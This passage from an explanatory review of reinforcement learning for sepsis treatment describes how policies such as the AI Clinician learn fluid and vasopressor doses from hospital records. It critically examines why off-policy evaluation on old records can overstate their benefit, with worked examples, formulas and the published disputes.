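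The computer then counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each dose combination, and turned the counts into probabilities. It used those probabilities to solve the Bellman equation directly, by policy iteration. This method starts with an arbitrary policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to the treatment with the highest long-run value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

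To limit the risk of strange advice, the researchers excluded options that appeared fewer than five times in the data. Even so, they had little data for each option. They used 80% of the Boston patients for learning, or 13,666 people with about 14 blocks each. That comes to about 260 blocks per state, or about 10 for each dose combination if doctors had used all 25 equally often.

### One patient, one recommendation

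Suppose a patient has had sepsis for eight hours, with low blood pressure and rising lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The patient, counts and values in this example are invented, but the procedure is the AI Clinician's.

The system puts the patient's 48 variables on a common scale and finds the nearest of the 750 centres, which determines the patient's state. It then looks up what happened to earlier patients in that state. Suppose they could move to only three states: a better one with a value of 80, a similar one with a value of 50, and a worse one with a value of −10. Ignoring discounting, a value of 80 means a 90% chance of survival, because 90 − 10 = 80.

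| Dose combination | Times recorded | Became better | Stayed similar | Became worse | Long-run worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid level 5, vasopressor level 2 | 200 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 46.5 |
| Fluid level 3, vasopressor level 3 | 40 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 55.4 |
| Fluid level 1, vasopressor level 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Excluded |

For the second row, the average value of the next condition is (0.5 × 80) + (0.35 × 50) + (0.15 × −10) = 56, and discounting by 0.99 gives 55.4. The system therefore recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than most doctors gave. For each drug, it uses the median recorded dose in the chosen range, which might be 100 millilitres of fluid over the next four hours and 0.15 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Four hours later, it repeats the process with new measurements.

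The recommendation depends on 40 cases. If five of the patients who improved had worsened instead, the system would have recommended the first combination. All three patients who received the third combination improved, but the system excludes it because three patients are too few to trust.

### What the AI Clinician recommended

Komorowski and colleagues repeated the clustering and learning 500 times with different random selections of Boston patients. They kept the policy with the highest lower limit on its estimated value, then tested it on the second database. That database did not record 90-day survival, so they used survival to hospital discharge instead.

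On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the learned policy. Doctors' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommended ones 58% of the time, and their fluid doses 36% of the time. Since doctors gave vasopressors only 17% of the time, at least 41 of those 58 percentage points come from times when they gave none. When the vasopressor doses differed, the doctors' dose was lower in 75% of cases.

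The researchers estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' policy. They used weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that relies on patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would recommend. Other researchers have disputed the result. Taken literally, a value of 84.5 would mean that fewer than 9% of patients died, compared with the actual 16.4%. The researchers note in their 2018 paper that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed, so such a large gain from adjusting two old treatments would be extraordinary.

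Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended doses, and it rose as actual doses went further above or below them. This association in the records may not be causal, because a patient who needs an unusual dose may already be more likely to die.

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended the system's safety by showing that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time. But in a state with 260 blocks, 5% is only 13 examples, and in the other 237 states doctors had chosen the recommended combination 5% of the time or less.

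They also simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of them died, compared with 22.5% of real patients. The model can therefore reproduce the results of the treatment it was built from, but this comparison does not test its predictions for patients treated differently. The researchers described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

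### Neural networks instead of 750 states

The AI Clinician would give the same doses to any two patients in the same state, even though they may differ in important ways. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues had already tried to avoid this problem in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), which built on a 2016 version of the AI Clinician. They kept the Boston database, the four-hour blocks and the 25 dose combinations, but fed each patient's 47 measurements directly into a neural network, which estimated the long-run worth of each combination.

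They trained it much as in fitted Q iteration, with three changes:

- **Two networks for each target.** One network picks the best next treatment and a slower-changing copy scores it. This reduces the tendency to overestimate, which arises when the same network does both.
- **Separate estimates for patient and dose.** One part of the network estimates how well the patient is doing, and another estimates how much each dose adds. A patient about to go home will probably do well under many doses, and this should not make the dose look good.
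- **More practice on surprises.** The reward comes only at the end of a stay, so most examples carry little information. Training uses the examples with the largest errors more often.

In a second version, another network, called an autoencoder, first compressed the measurements into a shorter summary. Both versions used a reward of +15 if the patient survived the hospital stay and −15 if the patient died. The researchers chose hospital survival over 90-day survival because many things they could not observe might affect a patient over 90 days.

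To convert a policy's value into a death rate, the researchers grouped test patients by the value of the treatment they had received and calculated the share who died in each group. They estimated mortality at 13.9% under the doctors' policy, 12.8% under the first network and 11.2% under the version with the autoencoder. The paper's summary reports a reduction of up to 3.6 percentage points, although the central estimates differ by 2.7. The larger figure matches the difference at the most favourable end of both margins of error.

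The autoencoder version had the lowest estimated mortality, but in another check, patients tended to do better the further their doctors' fluid doses were from its recommendations. The policy therefore looked weak on one of the two treatments it was meant to improve.

The networks' policies also differed from the later AI Clinician's on vasopressors. Raghu and colleagues found that their policies, especially the one with the autoencoder, used these drugs sparingly, as doctors did, whereas the AI Clinician would have nearly doubled their use in its test database. Both teams used records from the same Boston hospital and the same dose ranges. They differed in how they described patients, which deaths they counted and how they trained their policies, and those choices may have affected the recommendations as much as the patients' outcomes did.

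More complex methods were not necessarily better. *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, 2019) compared several methods under the same reward and evaluation. Q-learning with a simple table did as well as deep Q-learning, and adding the patient's history to the state helped. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu and Komorowski, 2018) reported better estimates from blending a learned policy with the doctors' policy.

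### Rewards for recovery as well as survival

A reward that arrives only at death or survival gives the computer little help in judging an individual dose. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, therefore added smaller rewards along the way, based on the SOFA score and lactate. If $\Delta S$ and $\Delta L$ are the changes in SOFA score and lactate from one block to the next, the reward is

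$$r = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta S = 0 \text{ and } S > 0] - 0.125\,\Delta S - 2\tanh(\Delta L)$$

The first term subtracts a little when organ failure persists unchanged, and the next two reward improvement. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points. Survival still adds 15 points, and death subtracts 15.

The researchers wanted the smaller rewards to guide learning without outweighing survival, but these rewards give lactate much more weight than the SOFA score. A fall of 1 millimole per litre in lactate earns 1.5 points, as much as a fall of 12 points in the SOFA score, which is half of its range. Because the lactate reward is capped, a patient whose lactate fell by 1 in each of four blocks and then rose by 4 in a single block would earn about 4 points, before discounting, despite finishing at the same level.

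This version's recommendations looked reasonable for patients with medium SOFA scores, whose mortality was lowest when doctors gave the recommended doses. The pattern disappeared among the few patients with scores above 15. The researchers warned against relying on the policy for these patients, who are the sickest and arguably need good advice most. They also cautioned that their numerical estimates of the policy's value might be unreliable.

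Later studies found that results depend heavily on the choice of reward. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) compares seven rewards. Estimated mortality under the resulting policies ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for doctors. The reward that led to the highest estimated mortality when used alone led to the lowest when combined with another. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* reports that changing the reward, the length of a time step, the input variables or even the random numbers used in training can substantially alter the learned policy.

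### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learned a reward from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a hospital stay ends, instead of choosing its weights by hand. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays from a newer version of the Boston database. A large language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died, and 3 to 5 were for survivors with a poor, partial or good recovery. The model also rated how much information each summary contained about sepsis treatment.

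Three doctors independently scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 versus 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then formed pairs of patients with different scores and trained a neural network to give a reward for each state and treatment. If $R_i$ is the sum of these rewards over patient $i$'s stay, the probability that patient $i$ had the better course than patient $j$ is

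$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

For example, totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that patients with higher scores receive higher totals. Pairs count for more when their scores are further apart and their summaries are more relevant to sepsis treatment.

Tan and colleagues compared the resulting policy with policies trained on survival alone, on SOFA and lactate, and on an early-warning score based on vital signs. They measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and related this distance to patients' outcomes, adjusting for age and severity of illness. For mortality, the new policy did about as well as those based on survival or on SOFA and lactate. Doses closer to its recommendations had the strongest association with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock. The pattern was similar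 but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

Patients whose care was closer to the new policy also received less fluid and vasopressor. This is partly because the policy recommends low doses for milder cases, so patients whose care differed most from it had mostly received more. Confounding by severity of illness may also have biased the policy towards lighter treatment. The researchers present their results as associations and do not claim that following the policy would improve recovery.

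A reward learned from notes still contains value judgements. Under the scoring instructions, a rapid death that doctors might have prevented ranks below a slow death that they could not have prevented. This may be a sensible way to judge care, but a patient might disagree with the ranking.

### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study addressed the narrower question of when to add a second drug for septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors normally begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels by a different route, but no trial has established the best time to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals.

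The researchers divided the first 120 hours of shock into one-hour steps. The only two actions at each step were to start vasopressin or not. The state included blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and fluid received. It left out other information that might affect the decision, such as the source of the infection.

The researchers used fitted Q iteration. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, the reward gave 1 point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for death. It added 3 points for a falling SOFA score and 1 each for falling lactate, a return to adequate blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose.

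They then applied the rule to 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended giving vasopressin to many more patients than doctors had, and usually earlier in the illness.

| Start of vasopressin at the other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
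| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (millimoles per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

When doctors' actions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower, after adjusting for measured differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Agreement was also associated with much lower odds of needing a kidney machine, but not a breathing machine.

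Testing at so many outside hospitals makes it less likely that the rule merely reflects the habits of a few California doctors, but it does not remove confounding. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. A factor that strong is fairly plausible in intensive care. For example, how quickly surgeons drain an abscess can matter a great deal, and the data did not include it.

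The result also depended on technical choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the confidence interval included 1, which means no effect. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the association was no longer statistically significant.

The Bottom Line questions the weights. If we count only survival time and death, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours, while a patient who dies after 100 hours scores 80. The review also points out that the researchers added no penalty to stop fitted Q iteration from favouring actions that no doctor had taken in a similar situation.

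Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in septic shock did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, and starting vasopressin earlier in selected patients might still help. But the rule is not very selective, because it would give vasopressin to nearly nine in ten patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule to treat patients.

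### Simulated sepsis patients

Researchers who develop learning methods also need simulated sepsis patients, so that mistakes harm no one. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) used a sepsis simulator. According to *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), the simulator tracks a few vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen, at coarse levels such as low, normal and high. The treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and a breathing machine, and a stay lasts at most 20 steps. The simulator leaves out fluids, which account for half of the AI Clinician's decisions.

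Oberst and Sontag wanted to find individual patients for whom a learned policy would have led to a very different outcome, so that doctors could review those cases. Even when the probability of every outcome under every treatment is known, different accounts of what would have happened to a particular patient can fit those probabilities, so they added an assumption called counterfactual stability. Suppose a patient ended up in condition A, and another treatment would have left A just as likely but made condition B less likely. The assumption implies that this patient would not have ended up in B under the other treatment. It is plausible, but no data can test it. In their simulator, the method exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that off-policy evaluation had rated too highly.

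Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, instead built a simulator from the records of about 17,000 Boston patients, largely following the AI Clinician's method. It has 716 states and the same 25 dose combinations. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, so a policy's value is the share of simulated patients who survive.

In this simulator, 78% of patients survive under the doctors' policy, 78% when the computer picks doses at random, and 88% under the best possible policy. Random dosing does as well as the doctors because of how the simulator treats rare doses. If a combination of doses appears no more than 20 times in a state, the simulator replaces its effects with the average effects of the more common combinations there. A reckless dose therefore does no more harm than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which makes the simulator unsuitable for studying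 whether a learning system would hurt patients by trying unusual doses.

The best policy's ten-point advantage holds in the simulator, which treats the estimated probabilities as true. Some of that advantage might be due to chance and disappear in a hospital, because the policy favours treatments that happened to go well in a limited number of patients.

Choudhary and colleagues tested five common learning methods. Even after careful tuning, these needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients to settle on a policy. Q-learning needed about 286,000, nearly 17 times the number of patients in the records, and reached a survival rate of 84%. The method that settled fastest reached only 79%, barely better than random dosing.

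The simulator also leaves out the danger of abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, which can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Its states do not record earlier doses, so a policy could switch from no vasopressor to the maximum dose and back without any penalty for the change itself. Choudhary and colleagues intend the simulator for comparing learning methods and warn against using it to draw conclusions about treating patients.

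## Can old records show that a learned policy beats doctors?

Komorowski and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate that the AI Clinician would keep more patients alive than doctors had. They had not treated anyone by its policy. Off-policy evaluation methods give more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy, predict outcomes with a model, or combine the two.

### Reweighting patients

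Importance sampling keeps the patients' real outcomes but changes how much each patient counts. If the new policy would give a treatment more often than doctors did, the patients who received it count for more.

The weight comes from the probability of a patient's whole history $H$, meaning all the states and treatments of a stay. Under a policy $\pi$ this probability is

$$P_\pi(H) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

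Only the factor $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ depends on who chooses the treatment. The others describe the condition in which patients arrive and how their bodies respond. If we divide the probability of a history under the new policy, $\pi_e$, by its probability under the doctors' policy, $\pi_b$, those other factors cancel:

$$w(H) = \frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

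The value of the new policy is the average total reward $R$ over the histories it would produce. With these weights, we can rewrite it as an average over the histories that doctors did produce, and estimate it from $N$ recorded patients:

$$V^{\pi_e} = \sum_H P_{\pi_e}(H)\,R(H) = \sum_H P_{\pi_b}(H)\,w(H)\,R(H) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n$$

This calculation requires researchers to estimate from the records the probability that doctors would give each treatment in each state, but it does not require a model of the disease.

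In an invented example, doctors give drug A to 80% of patients in a certain condition and drug B to 20%. A new policy would give A to 40% and B to 60%. Patients on A get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and patients on B a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Suppose that among 100 recorded patients, 30 received B by chance, rather than the expected 20. All 30 survived, as did 56 of the 70 on A. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is then (56 × 0.5 + 30 × 3)/100 = 118%, which is impossible.

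The impossible result comes from the ten extra patients on B, each with a large weight. Weighted importance sampling corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The weights in the example add up to 125, so the estimate falls to 94%. This version always stays within the range of outcomes in the records, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient has any weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

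### Predicting outcomes with a model

A model-based estimate uses the records to learn how patients respond to treatment, then predicts what would happen under the new policy. One common version, fitted Q evaluation, works like fitted Q iteration but does not look for the best next treatment. Its targets use the treatments that the policy under test would give:

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

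This method can learn from every patient, so its estimates vary less from sample to sample. But if the model is wrong, adding more patients' records may not correct the estimates. The risk of error is greatest when the same kind of model also produced the policy, because the policy will favour treatments whose effects the model overestimates.

A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses reweighted patients to correct it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a formula that works backwards from the end of each stay:

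$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[\,r_t + \gamma \hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken at step $t$, and the bracketed term is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

Suppose a model of the 100 patients wrongly predicts 90% survival on both drugs. That would mean 63 survivors on A, which is 7 too many, and 27 on B, which is 3 too few. The weighted correction is (−7 × 0.5 + 3 × 3)/100, or 5.5 percentage points. Adding it to the predicted 90% gives a doubly robust estimate of 95.5%. If we apply the observed survival rates, 80% on A and 100% on B, the new policy's survival rate would be 92%. The doubly robust estimate is much closer to this than the original estimate of 118%.

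The method is "doubly" robust because its estimates are right on average if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are correct, but not necessarily if both are wrong.

### Why long stays defeat these methods

Each decision multiplies a patient's weight by another ratio. With the ratios in the example, a patient who received B 13 times in a row would have a weight of about 1.6 million, while one who received A every time would have a weight of about 0.0001. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports that the largest weight in a registry of stroke patients was nearly a quadrillion.

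Many learned sepsis policies recommend one dose combination in each state and give every other combination zero probability. A patient therefore drops out of the estimate if the doctor's dose differs from the policy's even once. If doctors match the policy with probability 0.7 at each of 13 decisions, they match it throughout in about 1% of stays ($0.7^{13} \approx 0.0097$), which leaves about 37 of 3,855 patients.

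| Chance of a match at each decision | Stays of 4 decisions that match throughout | Stays of 13 decisions that match throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 25% |
| 70% | 24% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.01% |

A match rate of 70% is generous, since doctors' fluid doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations only 36% of the time. The table also shows that short stays are much more likely to match, so the patients who remain are not typical.

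Even among the patients who remain, a few may have most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) explains the effective sample size as the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise average. If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it is about 4. In the stroke registry, it was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%.

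Rewards that arrive during treatment can help, because per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. A later mismatch between the policy and the doctor then doesn't affect the weight of an earlier reward. In diabetes, for example, a patient could earn a reward whenever blood sugar is in the right range. But if the only reward is for surviving the hospital stay, every decision comes before it, so it is still weighted by the whole product of ratios.

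### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues measured how serious the problem was for sepsis. They sorted the conditions of 19,275 patients into 750 states, learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data.

On average, only 25 test patients received the recommended treatment throughout. Their stays averaged about 15 hours, compared with about 52 hours for all patients. An estimate based on them therefore provides little evidence about how to treat someone over several days.

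The estimate is also very imprecise. With 25 equally weighted patients and a death rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Raghu and colleagues' best policy had an estimated advantage of 2.7 points over doctors.

Gottesman and colleagues then tried the policy of always giving the treatment doctors chose most often in each state. No policy that assigns a single treatment to each state could be closer to what the doctors did. Even so, only 167 patients received the policy's treatments throughout their stays, which averaged 6 blocks.

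They compared five ways of estimating a policy's value:

- **Unweighted methods.** Per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust method gave results many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.
- **The model alone.** Its estimates for the learned policy were around 70, against about 30 for doctors. With no deaths at all and stays of average length, the value would be only about 51, because of discounting. A value of 70 would also require stays to be about half as long.
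- **The weighted doubly robust method.** It placed the learned policy above the doctors', but it inherited some of the model's optimism.
- **Weighted per-decision importance sampling.** The learned policy's clear advantage disappeared, and the highest-ranked policy was never to treat anyone.

"Never treat" ranked highest because the estimate kept only patients who had received no fluid or vasopressor, and they were less ill to begin with. In principle, giving large weights to very sick patients who went untreated would correct this, but the records contain almost no such patients.

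The same gap can mislead the learning algorithm. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm gave a higher value to minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely or never tried on them. The evaluation cannot reliably detect this mistake because it uses the same records.

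### Mortality curves that fit any policy

Komorowski and colleagues also used a simpler check, plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality that is lowest where the difference is zero seems to show that following the policy saves lives.

Gottesman and colleagues plotted these curves for their learned policy, a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. All three had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

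With the no-treatment policy, the difference is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference. The pattern is similar for the other policies because most recommended doses are small compared with the largest doses in the records. For example, three of the AI Clinician's four nonzero fluid levels are below 530 millilitres, while the top level has no upper limit. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the difference mostly reflects how much treatment the patient received, and therefore how sick the patient was.

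### Different policies from the same patients

Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether the learned recommendations were stable. They sorted the patients' conditions into 100 groups by k-means clustering, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups instead of 100, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Random choices among the 25 dose combinations would agree 4% of the time.

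Evaluating learned policies on old records may not reveal which is better. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, policies trained the same way except for the random numbers used recommended different vasopressor doses but had similar estimated values. Either the differences in dose matter little to patients, or the estimates are too crude to detect their effect.

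### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In the AI Clinician's own evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions of the model. Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this result made no clinical sense and cast doubt on the whole evaluation.

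They blamed importance sampling. If a patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the estimated value of the doctors' policy. But if the learned policy would have treated that patient differently, the patient gets little or no weight, so the death barely affects the learned policy's estimate. A policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the most difficult patients.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy was misleading because it covered only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. The doctors' policy resembled the no-drug policy more than the AI Clinician's did, yet it had the lowest value of the three. They argued that if the bias were strong, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no drugs. They also pointed out that importance sampling disregards cases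 where the doctor and the computer disagreed, regardless of which was right.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But the bias depends on which patients received treatment that matched the policy throughout their stays, and average doses do not show that. The reply omits the effective sample size and the severity of illness among those patients, which would have been more informative.

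Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 but had not received it by the time of their analysis, so they built their own version. They divided the records of 5,366 Boston patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, into one-hour blocks. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30%. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

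Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a small part of their data. Leaving out patients who received no drugs also removed one of the hardest decisions, when to start them. They suspected the patient in the example was unusual, since the doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. These are good reasons not to treat the re-run as a test of the AI Clinician. The re-run still shows that a policy with a high estimated value can give advice that looks dangerous.

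The two groups also disagreed about the test on the second database. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended. In the second database, receiving up to 1.2 litres less made no difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was far smaller, with 3,417 patients against 80,257, and that doctors do not know whether restricting fluid is harmful. They also acknowledged that the curves use each patient's average difference in dose, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less would count as having followed the policy.

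Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that off-policy evaluation in general is "a very difficult problem".

### Random doses that outscored doctors

Luo and colleagues tested the evaluation methods more widely, again on Boston sepsis patients. They compared ten policies using nine measures, three rewards, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, making 17,550 evaluations in total. Five of the policies were deliberately naive, including ones that gave random doses, no drugs or the maximum dose of every drug.

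The table shows some results for a reward based on an early-warning score. The reward subtracts points for abnormal vital signs and for death, so the best possible value is zero.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |

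The doctors' actual average was −4.39, so weighted importance sampling rated random doses above the doctors' treatment. The doubly robust method rated every policy far above the doctors' average and gave maximum doses for everyone a nearly perfect score. A policy trained to imitate doctors should score about the same as they did, but its doubly robust estimate was −0.36, which suggests that the whole doubly robust column is much too optimistic.

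The results depended on the reward. When it was based on survival, learned policies generally scored better than naive ones. One learned policy also did well among patients whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, with an estimated score of −1.90, compared with −3.41 for doctors. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that reinforcement learning may help particular groups. But this is one favourable result among thousands, and the estimate comes from the same methods that favoured random doses.

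One source of error is the estimate of how likely doctors were to give each dose. If doctors gave a dose 2% of the time and the estimate is 1%, the patient's weight is twice what it should be. Luo and colleagues found that errors tended to be largest for small probabilities, which also produce the largest weights. They tried calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, but it made the most extreme weights even larger.

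They recommend including naive policies, such as random dosing, in every evaluation. If random dosing appears to beat doctors, the most likely explanation is a faulty estimate. They also recommend comparing learned policies with a simple policy that imitates doctors, to see whether reinforcement learning adds anything.

### Newer checks

Researchers can keep more patients in the estimate by "softening" the policy, which means mixing it with the doctors' policy. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses

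$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^*] + \varepsilon\,\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

where $a^*$ is the recommended treatment and $\varepsilon$ is the share of decisions left to the doctors' habits. A mismatch now multiplies a patient's weight by $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, three mismatches still reduce the weight to a thousandth of what it would otherwise be, so long stays continue to count for little. The result is also an estimate for the mixture, which may do better or worse than the original policy.

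Another check is whether different methods agree. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which simulates sepsis patients, argues that importance sampling and simulation are each insufficient alone but provide stronger evidence when they agree. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that the methods share assumptions, so they can agree and still be wrong. For example, unmeasured confounding can bias every estimate in the same direction.

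*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* requires doubly robust and fitted Q estimates to differ by no more than 0.02. With the standard reward, they differed by 0.055 and failed the test. After the reward was adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007 and passed. Passing does not guarantee that either estimate is correct.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) uses a check from medical statistics. In a large randomized trial, patients assigned to different treatments are alike on average before treatment starts. Reweighting patients' records should produce a similar balance. If it doesn't, the estimated probabilities of treatment may be wrong, or there may be too few patients to tell.

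They applied the check to Boston sepsis data with the usual 25 dose combinations. In test patients, reweighting improved the balance only for the first two of up to 18 decisions. For fluid alone, with five possible doses, it did so for the first four. With 25 combinations, there are already 15,625 possible treatment sequences after three decisions, almost as many as the 17,083 admissions from which Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician.

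Capping the largest weights and dividing by the sum of the weights, as in weighted importance sampling, are two common ways to stabilize the estimates. Both made the balance look better, but over long stays they gave almost the same result as not reweighting at all, so the improvement was not real. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for long stays, and they argue that the studies' results are not statistically robust in either case. Good balance would be necessary but not sufficient, because patients could still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

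Newer learning methods face the same difficulty. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose doses that doctors would likely give. A separate network then picks the proposal with the highest estimated long-term value. The doubly robust estimate for this policy was 0.214 higher than for doctors (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q evaluation gave a consistent result.

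Keeping to proposals that resemble doctors' choices reduced the number of extreme weights the researchers had to cap. But they acknowledge that it does not guarantee the records contain enough similar cases for every dose the policy selects. The confidence interval also does not account for confounding or for any error the two methods share.

### What a good estimate can establish

Records are most useful for evaluating small changes to what doctors already do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds policies from the treatments doctors most often chose for each type of patient. A policy might use only the two or three most common doses for a given condition and favour the one with the best outcomes. For sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis, the performance estimates for these policies had stronger statistical support than those for policies learned by reinforcement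 learning.

To estimate a death rate of around 20% to within two percentage points, researchers would need an effective sample of about 1,500 patients. They would also need to show that these patients resemble the people the policy is meant for, including those with long stays. Random dosing and no treatment should score worse than doctors, and the result should hold under reasonable changes to the states and rewards.

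An estimate that meets these conditions can show that patients who received certain common treatments did better on average than similar patients who did not. If there is also no unmeasured confounding, the difference is evidence that the treatment itself helped. That evidence can justify a clinical trial and help researchers choose which policies to test and avoid those that look worse than current care. Records cannot establish the effects of doses that doctors never gave to comparable patients, and Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers not to expect to find an excellent untried policy in the data.

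## Which errors in the data have misled learned sepsis policies?

Before a computer can learn from hospital records, researchers have to turn the records into states, treatments and rewards. A mistake at this stage usually also affects the records they set aside for testing, so off-policy evaluation can give a good score to a policy that learned from distorted data.

### Doses paired with the wrong condition

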